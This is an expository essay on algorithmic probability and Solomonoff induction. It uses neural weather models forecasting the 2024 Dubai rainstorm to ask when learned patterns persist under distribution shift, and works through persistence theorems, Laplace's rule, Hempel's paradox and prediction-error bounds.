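# Will a learned pattern hold when conditions change? What algorithmic probability guarantees, and on what conditions

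## The question and the concepts it needs

Algorithmic probability assigns higher probabilities to data sequences that shorter computer programs can produce. A sequence with no description shorter than itself gets a tiny probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as a general theory of prediction, and Leonid Levin refined it in the early 1970s. The theory bears on whether a pattern found in past data, by a person, a statistical formula or a neural network, will still hold when conditions change. Mathematicians have proved that, for an ideal predictor built on algorithmic probability, computable patterns tend to persist and the total prediction error is finite. These theorems hold only under certain conditions, and checking those conditions takes most of the effort in applying them.

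In April 2024, a storm over Dubai brought 60 mm of rain in twelve hours, averaged over a box 100 km on each side. The highest value for that box between 1979 and 2020 was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how three neural-network weather models, all trained on data from those years, forecast the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast a peak above 50 mm. FuXi forecast roughly the right time and place, but its peak stayed below the previous maximum of 33 mm.

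Sun and colleagues attribute the two successes to the models' training data, which included storms of the same type, as strong or stronger, from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They found no evidence that the models can extrapolate from weak storms to a strong one. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of another model, FourCastNet, and found that it could not forecast category 5 cyclones. When they removed those cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast category 5 cyclones in that basin with some skill.

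A model can also be right about one pattern and wrong about a related one, so asking whether the model still works is too coarse. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. One of them, FGN, gave better forecasts of storm position for about 90% of the 41 scored cyclones from 2025, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

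The source is the process that generates the data. Distribution shift occurs when the data a predictor learned from and the data it meets in use have different sources. Covariate shift is the special case in which inputs change in frequency while the rule linking input to output stays the same. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the standard formal version, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and test, but the distribution of outputs given an input, p(y | x), does not. In an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), people on two social platforms post about different things, but a given post expresses the same sentiment on either. In the opposite case, the inputs stay the same and the rule changes, as when a newspaper in another city sorts the same articles differently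 into local and world news.

The Dubai storm looks like covariate shift, because the physics that turns moist air into rain had not changed, but the northward flow of moisture exceeded anything on record for the region. Still, one storm is weak evidence of a shift. Sun and colleagues estimate that a day of such rain occurs about once every 150 years, and a 42-year record from a stable climate would have about a three-in-four chance of containing no such day. The forecaster faces the same difficulty whether or not the climate has shifted, since the model must predict from an input unlike its training inputs from the region.

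### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Even if the rule has not changed, the training data determine it only at the inputs they contain. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes this precise with a counting version of the No Free Lunch theorems, a family of results showing, roughly, that no learner beats chance on every problem.

Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen its value at m of them. Each of the n − m unseen inputs could have any of the k values, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data perfectly. At any given unseen input, each possible value occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions, so the data do not favor any value there over another.

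Their example uses the numbers 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. The learner sees that a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what it does to 0. There are 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, that agree with the three observations. For each of the 19 possible values, exactly 19^15 of these functions send 0 to that value. The function could return its input, which gives 0. It could also be x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19, which matches all three observations and gives 9. This is a pure case of covariate shift, because the learner must predict the output for an input it has not seen while the rule stays the same.

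Bayesian updating does not help the learner if all 19^19 functions start with equal probability. The 19^16 functions that fit the data remain equally probable, so each possible value at 0 has probability 1/19. Holding back some of the data as a test set does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who draws candidate functions at random until one passes the test. That function's values at all the remaining inputs are still uniformly random.

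Learning theory recommends restricting the search to a small family of functions, because a function from a small family that fits the training data will probably do about as well on fresh data of the same kind. But two families of the same size can lead to different answers. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b modulo 19, and the only one that fits the three observations is "return the input". There are also 361 of the form x^3 − 4x^2 + ax + b, and the only one that fits is the cubic that sends 0 to 9. Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic family from the answer they wanted, but family size gives no reason to prefer the straight lines, which would be the wrong choice if the true function were the cubic.

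So a learner that does better than chance on unseen inputs must have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The three weather models are a looser example. They learned from the same archive of past weather but disagreed about Dubai, so the archive alone did not determine the forecast. Whether a pattern will hold depends on both the bias and the data, so a theory of when patterns hold has to start from some particular bias.

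### From strings to algorithmic probability

Algorithmic probability is biased toward short programs. To define this bias, we treat all data as strings of 0s and 1s, which loses little generality. Hutter (2007) notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that even classification fits this format, as a sequence of alternating inputs and labels to be continued after the latest input.

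A probability measure μ describes the source. For each finite string x, μ(x) is the probability that the data begin with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of the two continuations of x add up to the probability of x, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). After x, the probability that the next symbol is a is μ(a | x) = μ(xa)/μ(x). A fair coin gives every string of n symbols probability 2^(−n). A source that emits only zeros gives probability 1 to every string of zeros and 0 to every other string. Both measures are computable, which means that some program can calculate μ(x) to any desired accuracy.

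A program may print a few symbols and then never print another, either because it halts or because it runs forever without printing. The probabilities of "x then 0" and "x then 1" can then add up to less than the probability of x, and the difference is the probability that the sequence stops after x. A function that meets only the weaker condition m(x) ≥ m(x0) + m(x1), with a value of at most 1 for the empty string, is called a semimeasure.

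The reference machine U is the computer on which we measure program length. It reads its program bit by bit from left to right, writes its output the same way and never erases what it has written. It is also universal, which means that for any other machine T of this type there is a finite string that, placed in front of any program for T, makes U produce what T would have produced (Müller 2019, *Law without law*). That string is in effect an interpreter for T written in the language of U.

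Once the machine U is fixed, description length can be defined exactly as Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) contrasts a string of one thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print, with a random thousand-digit number, which the program has to contain. K also applies to numbers, functions and sources once they are encoded. For a source μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest interpreter string that makes U, when fed random bits, output strings with exactly the probabilities given by μ. Choosing a different U changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, though that number can be large enough to matter.

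Now put coin flips on the input tape of U in place of a program that somebody wrote. Algorithmic probability M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l), so

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where p stops at the last bit that U had to read before it finished printing x, so that no program counts twice. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this as a change in what one takes to be random. If the history of the world were uniformly random, nobody could predict anything. If the code that generates the history is random, regular histories are common, because short codes come up often and many of them run in loops.

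A toy machine with only four kinds of program illustrates the arithmetic of M. The machine is not universal, but M works the same way on it.

| Coin flips begin with | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | zeros for ever |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0101… for ever |
| 110 | 1/8 | one 0, then nothing more |
| 111 | 1/8 | a copy of all the later coin flips |

The output begins with 0 under each of the top three programs and half the time under the copying program, so M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16. Only the zeros program and a quarter of the copying runs give 00, so M(00) = 17/32. Similarly, M(01) = 9/32. These two add up to 26/32, which is less than M(0) by 1/8, the share of the program that prints one 0 and stops. Ten zeros in a row rule out the alternating program and the stopping program. The copying program could still have produced them, but only if ten coin flips all came up 0, which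 is very unlikely, so the probability of another zero is about 99.99%.

The shortfall is a nuisance if one wants ordinary probabilities for the next symbol. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale. The normalised version P gives the empty string probability 1 and then, at each step, shares out the whole of the probability in proportion to M:

P(xa) = P(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In the toy case, after a single 0, M assigns probability 17/30 to another 0 and 9/30 to a 1, while P assigns 17/26 and 9/26. P(x) is never smaller than M(x). A universal predictor, also called Solomonoff induction, is the ideal forecaster that predicts with the conditional probabilities of M or P and updates them after every observation.

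### Dominance

Nearly everything the theory guarantees comes from one inequality. For every computable source μ and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

The coin flips begin with the shortest interpreter for μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)). If they do, the output begins with x with probability μ(x). All other programs can only add to M(x).

The only other fact the proof needs is that each such μ is the output distribution of some machine of the right type, which Müller quotes as a theorem. Hutter derives the same inequality in a different way, by writing M as a weighted average of the output distributions of all machines, with larger weights for shorter interpreters. This average is a sum of non-negative weighted terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Since P(x) ≥ M(x), the inequality also holds for P.

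This bound is strong because the factor does not depend on x. If 40 bits suffice to describe the source, M(x) never drops below roughly one trillionth of μ(x), whether x has ten symbols or ten billion. On a logarithmic scale, the universal predictor falls at most 40 bits in total behind a predictor that knew the source from the start. For a source that takes a million bits to describe, the bound is a million bits, so it guarantees little when the record is short.

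Müller uses three strings to illustrate which strings M makes more probable: a million zeros, the first million binary digits of π, and the results of a thousand tosses of a fair coin. If we invent program lengths of 50 bits for printing zeros for ever and 500 bits for printing the digits of π for ever, dominance gives the million zeros a probability of at least 2^(−50) and the digits of π at least 2^(−500). A fair-coin source would give either of them 2^(−1,000,000). The thousand tosses have 2^1000 possible results, with a total probability of at most 1, so fewer than one in a thousand of them can have M above 2^(−990). The coin-toss string is therefore almost certainly far less probable than the other two, even though it is a thousand times shorter. The digits of π look random although a short program prints them, so "simple" here has little to do with how a string looks.

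No program can compute M. Running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) for each one whose output begins with x gives an estimate that rises towards M(x). But a program that has printed nothing so far may still print something, and no general method identifies those that never will. Nobody can therefore tell how far the estimate is below M(x), so any predictor that people actually run is at best an approximation.

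Applying the theory to a case like the Dubai forecast takes several steps, in order. The first is to state the pattern as a yes/no test on the data, because the theorem on persistence bounds the exceptions to a stated test. The second is to bound the prediction errors when the source is unknown. Both bounds contain description lengths, so the numbers mean nothing until we choose a description language. We then check that the source is computable and simple enough for the bounds to be useful. Next, we determine which kinds of shift the guarantees cover and, if the rule itself changes over time, how much each change raises the error bound. The remaining steps are to examine how far a trained network falls short of the ideal predictor, whether networks favour short rules at all, and how well a trained predictor performs when tested under shift.

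## Stating a pattern as a test and bounding its exceptions

To bound the exceptions to a pattern, we first need a question about the record that a computer can answer. Müller uses a computable test, which is a program that takes any finite string and returns yes or no after finitely many steps. He calls the test sustainable if the empty string passes and every string that passes has at least one continuation, by a 0 or a 1, that also passes.

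The condition on continuations excludes patterns that are bound to end. For example, "at most five zeros and at most five ones so far" is a computable test, but no string of eleven symbols can pass it, so a sequence that passes ten times in a row must fail at the next symbol. The requirement that the test be computable also excludes patterns such as "the record so far is incompressible", because no program can decide, for every string, whether the string has a description shorter than itself.

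Müller's example is the test "at least 90% of the symbols so far are ones". For strings of ten or more symbols, the program counts the ones. A shorter string passes if it contains at most one 0, because it could still grow into a passing string of ten. The test is sustainable because adding a 1 never lowers the share of ones. It doesn't specify where the zeros fall, so the record may have no other pattern.

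A forecaster could apply this test to a weather model by writing 1 for each day the forecast was within 5 mm of the measured rainfall and 0 for every other day. "The model works" then means that the forecast has been within 5 mm on at least 90% of days, which a program can check every evening.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a record has passed a sustainable test at each of its first n steps. Let q_n be the probability, under normalised algorithmic probability P, that it fails at the next step. In his persistence theorem, Müller builds on earlier work by Hutter to prove that the sum q_0 + q_1 + q_2 + … is finite. Therefore q_n tends to zero as n grows.

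The proof begins by constructing a sequence that always passes. Start with the empty string, append a 0 if the result passes, and otherwise append a 1. One of the two must pass because the test is sustainable, and a program can find out which because the test is computable. Repeating this step forever produces an infinite sequence z. For the 90% test, z has zeros at steps 1, 20, 30, 40 and so on, and ones everywhere else. A program that tried 1 first would print only ones, and that sequence would work equally well.

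Now take the source μ that emits z with certainty. It is computable, and it gives probability 1 to the first n symbols of z, however large n is. By dominance, P gives those n symbols a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)). Let p_n be the probability under P that a record passes the test at all of its first n steps. Following z is one way to do so, and there may be many others, so

p_n ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) for every n.

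To pass n times, a record has to avoid failure at each step in turn, so p_n is also the product (1 − q_0)(1 − q_1)…(1 − q_(n−1)). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Since −ln(1 − q) is never smaller than q,

q_0 + q_1 + … + q_(n−1) ≤ −ln p_n ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound holds for the whole infinite sum.

A program for z needs only the test and a short search routine, which is the same for every test. The description length of z therefore exceeds that of the test by at most a constant, so a simpler test gives a smaller upper bound. If some other passing sequence has a shorter description than z, we can use that sequence in the proof instead and get a tighter bound.

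### What a 20-bit description buys

If the passing sequence has a 20-bit description, the chances of failure at each step add up to at most 20 ln 2, or about 13.9, so the average chance of failure over the first 10,000 steps is below 0.14%. Each step with a failure chance of one half or more cuts p_n at least in half, and p_n never falls below 2^(−20), so there are at most 20 such steps. By the same reasoning, at most 131 steps have a failure chance of 10% or more, and at most 1,379 have a failure chance of 1% or more.

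Each q_n is the chance of a first failure, given an unbroken run up to that point. Therefore 13.9 is not an expected number of exceptions, although Müller describes the sum as a measure of the total exceptions to the rule. The theorem gives no bound on what happens after the first failure. If occasional exceptions are expected, the test needs to allow for them, as the 90% example does.

The bound is also compatible with early failure. Before any data arrive, it guarantees only that the pattern will hold for ever with probability at least 2^(−20), about one in a million. The pattern earns its credibility by surviving. As n grows, p_n can only fall, and since it cannot fall below 2^(−20), it settles at some positive limit p_∞. This limit is the probability that the pattern never fails. Given that the pattern has held n times, the probability that it will hold for ever is

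p_∞ / p_n,

which tends to 1. If p_∞ were 0.0010 and p_100 were 0.0012, for instance, a run of 100 passes would leave the pattern with an 83% chance of never failing. Hutter gives the same argument for a predictor watching a single fixed sequence.

This conclusion is stronger than the claim that the next failure becomes unlikely. Under a much older rule for the same problem, the chance that a pattern breaks at the next step keeps falling, yet the pattern is still certain to break eventually.

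### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace treated a record of successes and failures as tosses of a coin of unknown bias θ, with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. After n successes in n trials, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

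That seems reasonable for a single day. Over longer periods, the probability of k further successes is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). A run of 100 successes has a 101/201 chance, or about 50%, of lasting another 100, and a run of a million has about the same chance of lasting another million. For any n, the probability goes to zero as k grows without limit. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this odd result with someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black. Under the formula, that person must give a 99% probability to the next ten being black, but zero probability to an endless run of black ravens.

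This happens because the starting assumption lets θ be any number between 0 and 1, with no value favored. The exact value θ = 1 then has probability zero, and Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero. After 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's assumptions give a probability of 99.996% that at least 99% of all ravens are black, and a probability of zero that all of them are. The failure chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which shrink but have an infinite sum.

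Hutter finds that assuming a finite population of ravens, rather than an infinite one, hardly helps. If there are N ravens and we have seen n, all black, the probability that the rest are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). With a million ravens and 1,000 observed, that is about 0.1%. Yet in practice, people are confident of such generalisations after seeing only a tiny fraction of the cases.

Hutter fixes this by assigning half of the initial probability to θ = 1 and spreading the other half evenly. After n successes, the chance that the run never ends becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99% for n = 100. The chance that the next trial fails drops to 1/(n + 2)^2, about one in 10,000, and these chances have a finite sum over all n. After a single failure, the predictions return to Laplace's. Other values of θ, such as 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/6 for a given face of a fair die, should also get some of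 the initial probability. Hutter extends the method to all computable values of θ, weighting each by 2^(−K(θ)).

Müller's theorem works for the same reason as this repair. Dominance gives a fixed share of the probability to a source under which the pattern never fails, and no run of successes can reduce that share. Laplace's rule reserves no such share. The two therefore use different priors, and the data do not show which prior is right. If a coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000 on average, a run of heads will eventually end, and a forecaster who gave θ = 1 half of the probability at the start will be overconfident until it does.

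### When an unbroken run is likely to break

The simplest pattern is a sequence of only ones. Hutter shows that after n ones, the probability M assigns to the next symbol being 0, which would break the pattern, is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the description length of n.

The chance cannot be much smaller than this, because a program can take a description of n, print n ones and then print a 0. Such programs are only about K(n) bits longer than programs that print the ones alone.

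The probability of a break after n ones also cannot be much larger than 2^(−K(n)). The events "the first 0 comes after exactly n ones", for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities under M add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate each of these probabilities from below. A standard coding theorem then gives each n a description of about log2(1/probability) bits. If the probability were far above 2^(−K(n)), this description would be shorter than K(n) bits, which is impossible because K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n.

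Most numbers have no description much shorter than their binary digits. For most n, the chance of a break therefore lies between about 1/(n · (log2 n)^2) and 1/n, again up to a constant factor. After a million ones, the range is from one in 400 million to one in a million. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (Müller, 2017) describes the chance as falling roughly like 1/n, as it does under Laplace's rule. Unlike 1/n, however, 2^(−K(n)) has a finite sum over all n.

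Numbers with short descriptions are the exceptions. The number 2^20 is 1,048,576, and "two to the power twenty" is much shorter than the descriptions of most numbers that size. Suppose, for illustration, that the description of 2^20 takes 10 bits and that of an ordinary number nearby takes 20. A break after exactly 2^20 ones is then about a thousand times as likely as a break after the ordinary number. Hutter admits that it looks odd to fear doomsday more on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day. He points out that people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000 because of the date, and that the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. Still, nothing unusual happens on most easily described dates, and the finite total prevents M from giving many of them a high chance of a break. A forecaster who does not know when the sequence began must also average over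 possible starting points, which smooths away the peaks in the probability of a break.

These exceptional numbers have a larger effect on the chance that the pattern holds forever. However long the run, there are always much larger numbers with short descriptions. Suppose that 10^100 has a 15-bit description. Ignoring constants, the chance of a break after exactly 10^100 ones is then about one in 33,000. From a million ones until the run passes 10^100, the probability that it will eventually end cannot fall much below this figure. Yet at almost every step in between, the chance of a break is far smaller. The probability that a pattern will last for a stated period is usually more useful than the probability that it will last forever.

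### What the bound leaves open

The theorem limits the sum of the failure chances but not when they occur. With a 20-bit description, a record might pass the test a million times, and the next step might still be one of the 20 where failure has an even chance. Hutter notes that, after a fixed number of observations, total bounds of this kind "give no guarantee on the next instance". For the same reason, the theorem can hold for two patterns that agree on the whole record so far and then diverge.

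The probabilities q_n also depend only on the test's answers, but a forecaster has usually seen the data. For example, a record of 90 ones followed by ten zeros has passed the 90% test at every step, since 90 ones out of 100 symbols is exactly 90%. A forecaster told only that the record has passed 100 times has to average over every record that could have done so, including a run of 100 ones, which could not fail at the next step. Someone who can see the ten zeros has good reason to expect another, which would break the pattern, because the source appears to have changed ten steps ago. For the test "the latest symbol is 1", seeing the data adds no information, because the test's answers reveal the whole record.

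A more basic question is what kind of probability P is. Müller postulates, as a claim about physics, that algorithmic probability gives the actual chances of what any observer will experience next. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling, even if it is too simple to hold beliefs. If P is chance in this sense, the theorem describes what will happen to patterns in the world.

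A forecaster who does not accept the postulate can still use P as a degree of belief. The theorem then shows that anyone who starts with P, and learns only that a pattern has held many times, will become almost certain that it will continue. Whether it does continue depends on the source. If the weather model's errors are going to grow next year, they will grow however improbable that is under P. Showing that the forecaster's confidence is accurate therefore requires an assumption about the source. The error bounds in the next step assume that the source is computable.

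### Confirming cases that lower belief

The chance that a pattern never fails, given only that it has held n times, is p_∞/p_n. This chance never falls as n grows, because p_n never rises. That does not show that every further success counts in favor of the pattern, an idea philosophers know in one version as Nicod's criterion, by which seeing a black raven raises the probability that all ravens are black.

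The criterion leads to Carl Hempel's paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple is a case of the second statement, so it should also count as evidence that all ravens are black. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) listed the paradox among the unresolved problems in the theory of universal prediction. Leike and Hutter answered in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) that the universal predictor does not obey the criterion, so the conclusion about apples does not follow.

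Their example uses a reference machine that assigns almost all of the probability to three explanations. With probability 1/2, every object is neither black nor a raven. With probability 1/4, every object is a black raven. With probability just under 1/4, the first object is a black raven and all later ones are ravens of some other color. The small remainder goes to everything else, which keeps the machine universal. At the start, the probability that no raven will ever be non-black is at least 75%. After one black raven, the first explanation is ruled out and the other two are almost equally probable, so the probability falls to about 50%.

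In general, an observation lowers belief in a hypothesis when it eliminates a larger share of the probability for the hypothesis than of the probability against it. Here the black raven eliminated two-thirds of the probability for the hypothesis and almost none of the probability against it.

Leike and Hutter prove results that hold for every universal reference machine. Suppose that the observations follow a computable sequence that contains no non-black ravens. The probability of "all ravens are black" under M then tends to 1, but more slowly than any computable rate. It also falls infinitely often, even if every observation is a black raven.

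These falls come from programs that print the record so far and then stop printing. Leike and Hutter count these programs as compatible with the hypothesis because they never print a non-black raven, and each new observation eliminates some of them. Normalisation removes their share of the probability. Under P, belief falls only finitely many times on such a sequence, and from some point on every observation raises it. This is a practical reason to use P, as Müller does, when asking whether a pattern will persist.

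Even under P, a black raven can lower the probability that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter show that any computable sequence in which something other than a black raven keeps appearing has a step where a black raven, had it appeared instead, would have done this. In a sequence of only green apples, for example, P eventually gives most of its probability to the program that prints apples forever. A black raven would rule out that program, and a fixed share of the remaining programs go on to print a non-black raven.

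The results for computable sequences do not carry over to random data. If each observation is drawn with equal probability from the three kinds of object the hypothesis allows, the reference machine and the draws can affect whether belief rises or falls at a given step.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is false as a general rule. They support this with an example that I. J. Good published in 1967, which doesn't depend on algorithmic probability. One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world. So if the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, drawing a black raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%.

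The same can happen with a forecasting model that has passed every check. If it passed the latest check on a day when the weather was unlike anything in the record, the observation may count more as evidence that conditions have changed than as another success.

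## Bounding prediction errors when the source is unknown

Suppose rain falls at random on half of all days. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day has the probability exactly right, but still cannot say whether it will rain tomorrow. We therefore measure accuracy on a random source by comparing the announced probability with the true probability, rather than with the actual weather.

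Write 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one, as Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) do in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. After the record x, the true probability of rain is μ(1 | x), and the universal predictor announces P(1 | x). The squared error for the next day is

(P(0 | x) − μ(0 | x))^2 + (P(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))^2.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if μ is computable, the expected total of these errors over an endless record is at most K(μ) ln 2. The expectation is an average over all the records μ could produce. The predictor does not require μ or K(μ) as input.

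### From dominance to squared error

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) is mainly about predictors that only approximate the ideal one and have weaker guarantees, but it also sets out the tools for the classical proof. The proof starts from dominance, which means that P(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x, so log2(μ(x)/P(x)) is at most K(μ). The average of this logarithm over all strings of length n, weighted by their probability under μ, is the KL divergence D_n between μ and P. D_n is the expected number of extra bits needed to store a string of length n drawn from μ in a code designed for P. Since the logarithm never exceeds K(μ), neither does its average, so D_n ≤ K(μ) for every n.

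The chain rule then splits this total across the time steps. The probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, so the logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/P(x) is a sum with one term per symbol. D_n is the expected value of this sum, which equals the sum over the first n steps of the expected KL divergence between the true forecast and the predictor's. None of these divergences is negative, so they can't cancel out, and their total over all steps is at most K(μ) bits.

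Finally, the squared error of a forecast is at most ln 2 times its KL divergence in bits. If the true chance of rain is 70% and the forecast is 50%, for instance, the squared error is 0.08. The divergence is 0.119 bits, and multiplying by ln 2 gives 0.082. Adding up over all steps,

expected total squared error ≤ ln 2 · (D_n for n → ∞) ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

Some authors give half this figure, because Solomonoff counted only the error in the probability of a 1. With two symbols, the error in the probability of a 0 is the same size, so counting both doubles the total. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1986) gives the bound as b ln √2, half of b ln 2, for a source with a b-bit description.

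### What the bound buys for a 200-bit source

If the source has a 200-bit description, the expected total squared error is at most 200 ln 2, or about 139, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 at no more than about 13,900 steps. In a rain forecast, a squared error of 0.01 means the stated chance of rain is off by about 7 percentage points. Making 13,900 forecasts takes 38 years at one a day and 19 months at one an hour. Because the bound limits the number of observations rather than the time they take, it is much more useful where data arrive quickly.

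Solomonoff describes a constant total error as much less than that of conventional statistics, which grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. That is true only for very long records. Laplace's rule, applied to a fair coin, accumulates a total squared error of roughly half of ln n, which is about 7 after a million tosses. It would need about 10^120 tosses to reach 139. The universal predictor need not do worse than Laplace's rule here. Dominance also holds with Laplace's rule in place of μ, so the predictor's total log loss can exceed that of Laplace's rule by at most the rule's description length. Unlike Laplace's rule, the universal predictor also has a guarantee for sources that are not coins.

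A bound on the expected number of errors could still allow a small chance of a very large number. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) rule this out in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. The expected total of these distances is also at most K(μ) ln 2. For a 200-bit source, the expected number of steps with a distance of 0.01 or more is therefore at most about 13,900. They show that the chance of more than about 15,900 such steps is below one in 22,000.

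The choice of error measure matters for rare events. If a flood has a 1% chance and the forecast gives it 0%, the squared error is only 0.0002, while the Hellinger distance is 0.01, fifty times as large. But the Hellinger bound does not ensure that the predictor estimates the odds accurately as events become rarer. In Hutter and Muchnik's example, the source emits a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n^3), so it has a 45% chance of never emitting one. After a long run of zeros, the universal predictor assigns a 1 a probability of at least 1/n^2, up to a constant factor. The difference between the predicted and true probabilities goes to zero, but their ratio grows at least in proportion to n, so the predictor overstates the odds of a 1 by a factor that increases without limit. For the symbols that actually occur, the ratio tends to 1 with probability 1.

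The same bound also applies to decisions. Suppose that two people choose actions whose losses lie between 0 and 1, one relying on the universal predictor and the other on the true probabilities. According to Chernov and colleagues, half the squared difference between their expected losses, summed over all occasions, has an expected value of at most K(μ) ln 2. For the 200-bit source, the person using the universal predictor can expect to do worse by 0.1 or more on at most about 27,700 occasions.

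### No independence, no stationarity

Many textbook error bounds assume that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This assumption lets them limit the error of a forecast made after n observations, typically to an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. Solomonoff's theorem limits only the total error across all forecasts.

The derivation above made no such assumption. The probability μ(1 | x) can depend on every day in the record and on the record's length. Tomorrow's rain may depend on last month's, the chance of rain may vary with the seasons, and the climate may get wetter every decade. The derivation allows all of this as long as one program can compute the probabilities, and K(μ) then includes the bits needed to describe the seasons and the trend. Whether K(μ) is small, or even finite, has to be checked separately in each case.

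The theorem assumes that the whole record, past and future, comes from the same μ and the predictor updates after every symbol. A source that changes its behavior on a certain date satisfies the first condition if the program for μ includes the change.

### The errors still to come

A forecaster who already has years of data cares about future errors, and the total bound can be far too pessimistic about those. Chernov and colleagues consider a source that sends the same picture repeatedly. If the picture has 512 × 512 pixels in 24-bit color and no regularities, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so the total bound allows for an error of about 4.4 million. Yet any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times.

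The total bound can also be too low for the actual record, because it is an average over all the records μ could produce, and the actual one may be very unusual. Suppose that a fair coin has come up heads 1,000 times in a row. The universal predictor now puts most of its weight on the hypothesis that the coin always comes up heads. If K(1000) is 15 bits, it gives tails a probability of around 2^(−15), or 0.003%, when the true probability is 50%. The divergence at the next toss alone is about 6.5 bits, which may be more than the whole description length of a fair coin. This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, since such a run has a probability of 2^(−1000) and hardly affects the average. Chernov and colleagues prove that every computable source that gives every string a positive probability can produce such misleading records.

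They therefore derive bounds that start from the record x already seen. Let y be the data to come. Their first bound is

log2(μ(y | x)/M(y | x)) ≤ K(μ | x) + K(length of x) + constant,

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of μ when given x. Averaging over the possible continuations y and multiplying by ln 2 gives a limit on the expected squared error still to come. Since P(y | x) is never smaller than M(y | x), the limit also holds for the normalised predictor. With the repeated picture, one copy contains everything there is to know about the source, so K(μ | x) is close to zero and the 4.4 million shrinks to a constant.

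The term for the length of x is unwelcome because it tends to grow as the data accumulate. After a million observations it is usually 20 bits or more, even if the predictor has nothing left to learn. Chernov and colleagues' second bound replaces it with a term for how atypical the record is. The measure they use is the randomness deficiency,

d(x) = log2(M(x)/μ(x)).

This is large when the record has a much shorter description than data from μ normally would. For the 1,000 heads it is close to 1,000. The probability that a record from μ ever reaches a deficiency above k bits is at most 2^(−k), so a value above 10 has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. The second bound is

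log2(μ(y | x)/M(y | x)) ≤ K*(μ | x) + K(d(x) rounded up) + constant.

The bound includes the description length of the deficiency, which is far smaller than the deficiency when the deficiency is large. A number near 1,000 takes at most about 20 bits to describe, up to a constant, and a number near a million about 40. A highly atypical record therefore raises the bound on the forecaster's errors only slightly.

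K* is a stricter version of K(μ | x) in which Chernov and colleagues admit only programs that would produce the same μ however the record continued. Suppose a source emits exactly 1,000 zeros and then only ones, and the record consists of the 1,000 zeros. A program given this record can count its symbols and describe the source as "this many zeros, then ones", so K(μ | x) is close to zero. But the predictor cannot determine from the record that the change is due now, and it gives the next symbol only about a 2^(−K(1000)) chance of being a 1. K(μ | x) is therefore too small to bound the prediction error. The programs admitted under K* cannot use the record's length to locate the change, because that length would differ in a longer record, so K* stays near K(1000). If the record itself marks the relevant point, K* can be close to zero. K* never rises as the record grows.

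Suppose the record determines all but 30 bits of the 200-bit source, and describing the record's deficiency takes 10 bits. Ignoring the constant, the total expected squared error over all future steps is at most 40 ln 2, or about 28. The expected squared error at a single step can therefore exceed 0.01 at no more than about 2,800 future steps, compared with 13,900 at the start.

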